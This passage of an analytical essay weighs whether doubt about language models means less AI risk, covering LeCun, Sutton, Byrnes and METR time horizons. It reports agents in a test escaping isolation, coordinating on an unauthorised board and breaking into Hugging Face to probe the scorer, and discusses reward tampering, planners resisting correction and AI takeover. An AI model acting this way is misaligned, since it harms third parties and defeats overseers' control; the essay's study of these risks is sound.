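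To rely on Chollet's date for human-level AI as a forecast for the design he proposes, someone must believe both that program search is the missing piece and that researchers can finish the work in time. People who think larger language models will be enough can't rely on it that way, because they don't believe program search is the missing piece.

The argument is weaker against some of these forecasts than others. Only LeCun and Hawkins clearly tie their dates to their own designs. Sutton's forecast covers success by anyone, and Chollet revised his in response to what the companies achieved. The dates are also less similar than the headlines suggest, since LeCun's is a best case and nobody has found when Hawkins made his remark about "a few years". There is therefore less of a coincidence to explain.

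Another reply is that the four designers' ideas may fit together, so each could have found part of the answer. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* reports a post in which Sutton asks for agents that learn continually, world models and planning, high-level knowledge, and systems that learn how to generalise. Hawkins also wants continual learning, LeCun wants world models and planning, and Sutskever complains that current models lack the ability to learn how to generalise. Chollet's library of reusable programs is one possible form of high-level knowledge.

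How well that supports an early date depends on whether the designs are alternatives or parts of one system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 50% chance of working by 2035, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough for human-level AI, the chance of getting there by 2035 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If all four are necessary, it is at most 0.5⁴, or about 6%, because that figure leaves out the difficulty of connecting them. The reply that the ideas may combine therefore makes the critics look wiser, but it could easily mean that their dates are too early. Goertzel's experience with Hyperon suggests that connecting separate prototypes is a large job.

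### Critics without a design

Karpathy and Sutskever have not published a rival design, so comparing them with the other three critics is a rough check on whether having one makes critics optimistic. Armstrong's method gives Goertzel the earliest year, followed by Chollet, Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton.

Five cases can't show much. Two people can be picked from five in ten ways, so even if Karpathy and Sutskever had given the two latest dates, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The forecasts also have different targets, and Sutskever's secret approach arguably makes him one of the designers. Marcus isn't ranked because he has given no arrival date.

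Selection effects could explain Karpathy's and Sutskever's optimism even if neither has a design of his own. Both were founding members of OpenAI, which set out to build AGI, so neither is typical of researchers who doubt language models. Both made their predictions publicly, and Grace found that people who do so expect human-level AI sooner than people who answer surveys. A better test would survey a few hundred doubters, including many who have never worked on AGI, and compare their predicted dates with those of believers in the same survey.

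## Whether doubt about language models is a reason to expect less risk

Doubt about language models is a reason to expect less risk from AI only if nothing else is likely to reach human level soon. Astral Codex Ten disputes the comforting argument that human-level AI is far off because of the flaws critics see in language models. That argument leaves out this condition. Sutton, Chollet, Karpathy and Goertzel see the same flaws but expect human-level AI sooner.

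### What the diagnosis does to the odds

Human-level AI could arrive by 2035 in two ways. Language models could get there, or they could fail and some other design could succeed:

chance by 2035 = L + (1 − L) × R

L is the chance that language models succeed by then, and R is the chance that another route does if they fail.

| Reader | L | R | Human-level AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about language models | 30% | 10% | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% |
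| Accepts only the critics' diagnosis | 5% | 10% | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% |
| Accepts Sutton's whole forecast | Not stated | Not stated | About 39% |

The 30%, 10% and 5% are made-up figures that illustrate the calculation. The 39% comes from spreading Sutton's published odds evenly over the years between his dates.

A reader who accepts only the diagnosis has good reason to worry less about the next decade, since their estimate falls by more than half. But it falls that far only because R stays at 10%. If they thought other routes had a 34% chance, the total would be back at 37%. Sutton must believe something similar, because with a 5% chance for language models, his forecast implies an R of about 36%. The comforting argument works only if R is close to zero, and the diagnosis provides no evidence for that.

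A stall in language models might change R. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the big companies would spend a few months in confusion, try alternative designs they already had, and resume scaling from where language models had stopped. That would raise R, because those companies own the chips. But a stall would also suggest that human-level AI is harder than many people thought, and some investors would leave, which would lower R. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

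### LeCun's reasons for calm

LeCun's reasons for being calm about AI risk would apply just as well if human-level AI were five years away. He told Fridman in 2024 that people who predict an AI catastrophe make several false assumptions, starting with the idea that superintelligence will arrive in a single event. He expects machines about as smart as cats to come first, so he thinks people will learn how to control them as they improve. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun made a similar argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superpowered machine cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

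Gradual progress can still be fast. The best score on Chollet's latest benchmark rose eightfold in about two months, and a machine that went from cat-level to human-level intelligence in two years would pass through every stage in between but leave people little time to practise. Progress can also be uneven. LeCun told the Seoul audience that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, because attacking computer systems and building AI are both mostly software work.

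His second reason is that his own design lets developers add guardrails to the objective that the planner tries to minimise. Suppose a robot placing a bottle is scored on the bottle's distance from the right place, plus 1,000 if the robot predicts an injury. The planner will then reject any plan that it predicts will hurt someone. LeCun suggests "obey humans" as one guardrail, and another that overrides it if obeying would hurt other people.

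This protection works only if the world model predicts the injury and the formula penalises it. More searching can increase the risk, because a planner that tries millions of plans is more likely to find one that scores well through a mistake in the formula. LeCun admits that there will be no mathematical proof of safety and that some guardrails will be wrong at first. He expects engineers to correct them step by step, as they did with jet engines, and calls it ridiculous to think that one slight error would kill everyone. But unlike a jet engine, a capable planner might act to stop engineers from changing it if the change would lead to a worse score on its current objective.

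Guardrails in the objective also protect people only from systems that have such an objective. LeCun agreed in the same interview that language models are "not controllable". In Seoul he said developers can fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers. That is a weaker safeguard because it changes how a model tends to behave without checking each plan. If a language-model company or one of the other critics gets to human-level AI first, this part of his reassurance does not apply.

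He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have that desire because they are social species. Orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as people, live mostly alone and lack it. Developers have every incentive to build submissive machines, so he sees no reason for an AI to want power.

The usual answer is that an AI could seek power without a drive to dominate. More computing power helps with almost any goal, and a machine can't achieve anything once it is switched off. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of harmful behaviour that didn't require a desire to dominate. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board during a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700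 of them joined the break-in. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside sandboxes, or closed test environments, that were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that a better sandbox would have contained them. But OpenAI had asked them to do well on a test, and they attacked another company to do so without being told to. LeCun also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just made the same criticism and named it among the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree about the labs but draw opposite conclusions. LeCun's conclusion is hard to accept, because the labs he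 says can't build a sandbox are also building the most capable systems.

LeCun's remaining reason is that good AIs will keep bad ones in check. He described this to Fridman as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". That could work if many developers have systems of similar ability that fail in different ways. At Hugging Face, more than half of one developer's agents joined the attack, so near-identical systems might not be much help against each other. The approach would also fail if one system were far ahead of all the others.

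### Sutton and the succession of AI

Sutton's reason for calm should alarm many of the people he hopes to reassure. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it now is. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can arrange for everyone to stop. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them. He took the same attitude in remarks reported by BetaKit, saying that "doomers" are out of line and that fear is a bad basis for regulation.

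His argument therefore assumes that AI research succeeds. He gives about even odds that the technology will exist by 2040, so anyone who accepts his forecast but doesn't want AI to replace people has more reason to worry than before.

The main objection is that a change can be inevitable and still be terrible for the people who live through it. Parents usually have some reason to trust that their children will care about them, but nothing guarantees this for an AI that learned from a reward signal. A lack of central authority also probably doesn't make restraint impossible. Countries phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without a world government, although that was much easier than giving up AI would be.

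Sutton and LeCun also contradict each other, so someone who doubts language models can't take comfort in both of their views. LeCun says that a smarter machine has no tendency to take power, while Sutton expects the smartest beings to end up with it.

Sutton does propose a way to keep such agents useful. "The Era of Experience", a 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, suggests that feedback from users could adjust an agent's reward over time. An agent meant to improve someone's fitness might get rewards based on their heart rate and sleep, and the user could correct it if they disliked the results.

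Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan will fail for reasons no small fix can address. He expects it to produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits it. Byrnes has worked for years on agents that have a policy, a value function and a world model, the same main parts as in the Alberta Plan. Suppose, for example, that an agent gets a reward whenever its user presses a button marked "satisfied". It can earn the reward by doing the job well, by hiding its mistakes or by taking control of the button. A weak agent can't take control of the button, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

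### Byrnes and the design that comes next

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however much companies add to them, and this makes him more alarmed. In August 2025 he put the chance of doom from AI at 90% (Liron Shapira and Byrnes, 2025, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*). He explains his reasoning in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly.

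Byrnes starts from the claim that the human brain proves a better learning algorithm exists. He argues that this algorithm must be simple enough for the fairly small human genome to encode, and that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets without modification. Like Hawkins, he argues from the uniformity of the cortex, but he says that existing theories of the cortex conflict with each other and that their simulations are toys. He expects someone to find the real algorithm in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050.

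Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level by training on about one gaming graphics chip, a tiny fraction of the hardware that LeCun thinks it takes to match a brain. Training would use about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the computation that went into training GPT-4. The danger is that, if Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system, and governments that monitor large data centres would learn little about them.

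Byrnes also expects that getting from the point where the new design first looks relevant to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. In the AI 2027 scenario, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but text also limits how far imitation can take them. A system that learns without imitating has to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did at Go, and will seem useless compared with language models until it is close to human level. A little more training could then take it well past that level. Byrnes thinks the whole stretch would take two years at most, and possibly a single training run.

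If so, developers would probably reach superintelligence while still testing the new design, before releasing anything. LeCun's smart AI police would be much weaker systems. Byrnes doubts that several intermediate generations would solve this, because at least one jump between them would probably still be large enough for the newest system to overwhelm all the earlier ones.

Byrnes also warns that researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies of campaigners for a pause, because those campaigners mostly talk about language models. He thinks these researchers are usually sincere, and that they describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness". LeCun makes a version of this pitch when he argues for machines with built-in guardrails.

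People who doubt language models can be much more afraid of AI than others who worry about it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes a larger and less pessimistic group, whom he loosely associates with Anthropic's staff and the effective altruism movement. They give a 5% to 50% chance of human extinction if progress continues, and they don't expect a ruthless superintelligence by default. Byrnes does expect one, unless someone makes a technical breakthrough first.

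### Replies to Byrnes

A reply posted under *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new design might replace language models but argues that it would arrive in stages. Its inventors would have a poor version before a good one. They could combine the poor version with language models, or train it on human text, which would make it useful sooner and make the increase in capability more gradual. The first working version would probably need a huge cluster of chips. Someone with far more computing power would therefore have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

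The reply also disputes the example of Go. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in both Go and chess, and they got quite far using human games and rules of thumb. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from the level of a skilled human to far above the best one. Simple ideas can also take years to get right. An explanation of the core of modern language models would fit in about 30 pages, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

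Byrnes anticipated part of this. He argues that a new design could improve smoothly only if something held it back, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter answers that early versions might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, and that closing that gap would take a while. This seems more plausible, since almost every past AI method needed a long period of improvement after it first worked. Much of Byrnes's argument also depends on his estimate of one gaming chip, which he explicitly leaves undefended in the essay.

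Other readers think Byrnes's doubt about language models should have made him less worried about AI. They think people expect AGI within a few years only because language models have succeeded. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so if language models stall, these readers see no particular reason to expect a better design in the next five or ten years.

This is a good argument against very early dates, and Byrnes himself doubts that anyone will get there in under five years. It doesn't justify concluding that AGI is decades away, because small groups will soon be able to afford, for the first time, many experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. By one rough estimate, that is about 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of that size cost around $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. But nobody knows whether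 a brain's lifetime is the right comparison. Evolution also involved a vast amount of trial and error before any brain existed, and if a machine has to repeat much of it, the cost is far higher.

One participant in that exchange put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress on language models fizzles out. With R at 20% and L still at 5%, the earlier sum comes to 24%, which is between the invented reader's 14.5% and Sutton's 39%.

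The calculation so far covers only when human-level AI arrives. Risk also depends on how dangerous it is, and Byrnes thinks that depends on how developers build it. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers build it on language models and a 20% chance if they build it any other way.

| Reader | From language models | From other routes | Chance of catastrophe |
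|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about language models | 30% × 10% = 3.0% | 7% × 20% = 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Accepts only the diagnosis | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 9.5% × 20% = 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Accepts Sutton's forecast | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 34% × 20% = 6.8% | 7.3% |

The danger figures are invented, as is the split of Sutton's 39% into 5% and 34%. With these numbers, the diagnosis alone still lowers the risk, though by less than it lowers the chance that human-level AI arrives. Adding Sutton's timeline raises the risk above its starting level. Someone who thinks LeCun's guardrails would make his route safer could swap the 10% and the 20%, which would make the totals about 6.7%, 2.0% and 4.4%.

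### How much lead time a later date gives

A later date for human-level AI is useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare, and the amount of useful time depends on which kind of system gets there. Suppose language models reach human level in 2033. People will have had about ten years since ChatGPT to study that kind of system, argue about it and pass laws. Suppose instead that Byrnes is right and an obscure design reaches superintelligence in 2045, two years after most people first hear of it. That is twelve years later, but people would have only two years to study the system they need to control.

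Byrnes therefore wants safety researchers to work on the next design now, while it still seems irrelevant. He thinks they can because brains are already available to study. He thinks waiting for a leading developer to slow down would gain little. A group far enough ahead could use its lead for careful testing if it kept its algorithm secret, but he expects that to add months at best.

People would have much more time to prepare if LeCun is right. In 2024 he pointed out to Fridman that outsiders could monitor his group's progress because it published its research, and a cat-like machine would be an obvious warning. Sutton's plan for OaK is also public, so people can prepare for it before it exists. Sutskever's approach is secret, so outsiders will have little time to study it unless Safe Superintelligence publishes before scaling up.

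Byrnes objects to treating AGI as either imminent or hype. He says that if it were 25 years away, it would still deserve urgent planning now, as climate change and large building projects do. He estimates that even then, a superintelligence would be much more likely to kill him than everything else combined. Someone who finds that estimate far too high can still accept his point about planning.

### Whether today's safety work would carry over

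Most safety research today is about language models. One participant in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* says that people who work on them mostly expect alignment, the task of making an AI's goals match what people want, to advance through more of the same methods. These include:

- constitutions, which are written principles that developers train a model to follow
- deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers
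- inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general
- looking inside the network for signs that the model has recognised a test

On this view, a ruthless AI would result from developers moving too fast, or from the wrong developers reaching human-level AI first.

Byrnes disagrees in *Foom & Doom 2*, predicting that the next kind of AI won't be even "slightly nice" without a conceptual breakthrough. He argues that a language model picks up human habits, including decent ones, by copying what people write. A brain-like system would learn from people as humans do, without copying them word for word, and what it cared about would depend on its reward.

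Shapira interviewed Byrnes again, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, after noticing how capable Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become while staying friendly and open to correction. If Byrnes is right about where that friendliness comes from, it is good news about language models but only weak evidence that whatever replaces them will behave the same way.

How many of today's safety methods carry over would depend on the rival design. Chollet's original plan keeps a neural network to guide the search, and Karpathy expects the leading systems to remain giant neural networks, so methods for training and inspecting networks would still apply. Much less would apply to OaK, Sutton's design for an agent that keeps learning. Developers now test a model before release and can assume that its weights will stay the same afterwards. Sutton's agent could fail a test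 for a dangerous capability and acquire that capability a month later, so developers would learn little from a single test. Constitutions might still help if the agent could read them, but its reward would have to give it a reason to follow them.

Other work is less tied to language models. Sandboxes, monitoring of agents' network activity, outside inspection and rules on reporting incidents would be useful for any capable agent. Hugging Face showed that developers haven't mastered sandboxing. Byrnes also lists sandbox testing among what people should sort out before the next design arrives.

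### Harms that don't need human-level AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were below human level in many ways. LeCun thinks systems of their kind will never reach human level, and he may be right, but these agents were already capable enough to break in. Whether he is right also makes no difference to fraud, surveillance or any other misuse that today's systems can already be used for. If language models do stall short of human level, people will live with very capable but unreliable systems for longer, which is a reason to pay more attention to these harms.

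LeCun played down the risk from biological and chemical weapons in 2024, telling Fridman that studies increasingly found that a language model doesn't help someone build one if they already have a search engine and a library. He said that instructions are easy to get compared with the practical skill needed to follow them. As an example, he said that even fifty experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before one worked.

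That claim was about the models of early 2024, which mostly answered questions. Agents now carry out long tasks themselves, and attacks on computer systems don't require hands-on work or a laboratory. The argument from practical skill still has some force for weapons, but researchers have to test it again with each generation of models.

LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which the dominant companies could influence the rules so that smaller rivals can't compete, than about extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). He also told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Altman that AI could kill everyone are "incredibly destructive" because they terrify the public. Both concerns are legitimate, and neither depends on human-level AI. However, LeCun founded a smaller rival and would benefit from lighter rules.

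### How firmly the diagnosis stands in 2026

In the calculations above, L is as low as 5% for a reader who accepts the diagnosis. The best-known evidence against so low a figure comes from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. A model's horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

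In its January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14 hours in February 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

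People disagree about how seriously to take the top of this range. In the discussion of *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*, one commenter dismissed the 14-hour figure as noise from a nearly exhausted set of tasks, arguing that Opus 4.6 was not that much better than Opus 4.5. Another said that 4.6 felt like a junior engineer, unlike earlier models. Both could be right about their own experience, but the rise from minutes to hours is far too large for noise to explain, whatever the exact value for Opus 4.6.

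According to Anthropic's post, the doubling time is roughly four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working month of about 160 hours would take 3.3 doublings, a little over a year from Mythos Preview's test in March 2026. METR would need new tasks to check this, and a 50% success rate is well below what an employer would accept from a person.

These results weaken some parts of the diagnosis more than others. An agent that finishes a twelve-hour programming task half the time must keep track of a plan and recover from errors, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim of "no reasoning". The horizons give almost no evidence about robots or video, where he thinks language models are weakest. They also don't test whether a system keeps what it learned last week, so they don't answer Sutton's complaint about frozen weights. The scores could keep rising for years while both weaknesses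 remain, and the Hugging Face example suggests that companies don't need to fix them for AI to become dangerous in some ways.

A reader who set L at 5% two years ago should probably raise it. With R at 10%, every ten points added to L add nine points to the total chance by 2035, so raising L from 5% to 20% increases that chance from 14.5% to 28%.

Better language models may also raise R by helping researchers find whatever comes next. Byrnes doubts that this will matter much. He expects language models to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries, and thinks people will still make the discovery. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic counts against this view. If the estimate is right, language models could bring human-level AI closer without ever reaching it themselves. Byrnes says it should be clear "quite soon" whether they will scale,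 and he encourages others to prepare for the possibility that he is wrong.
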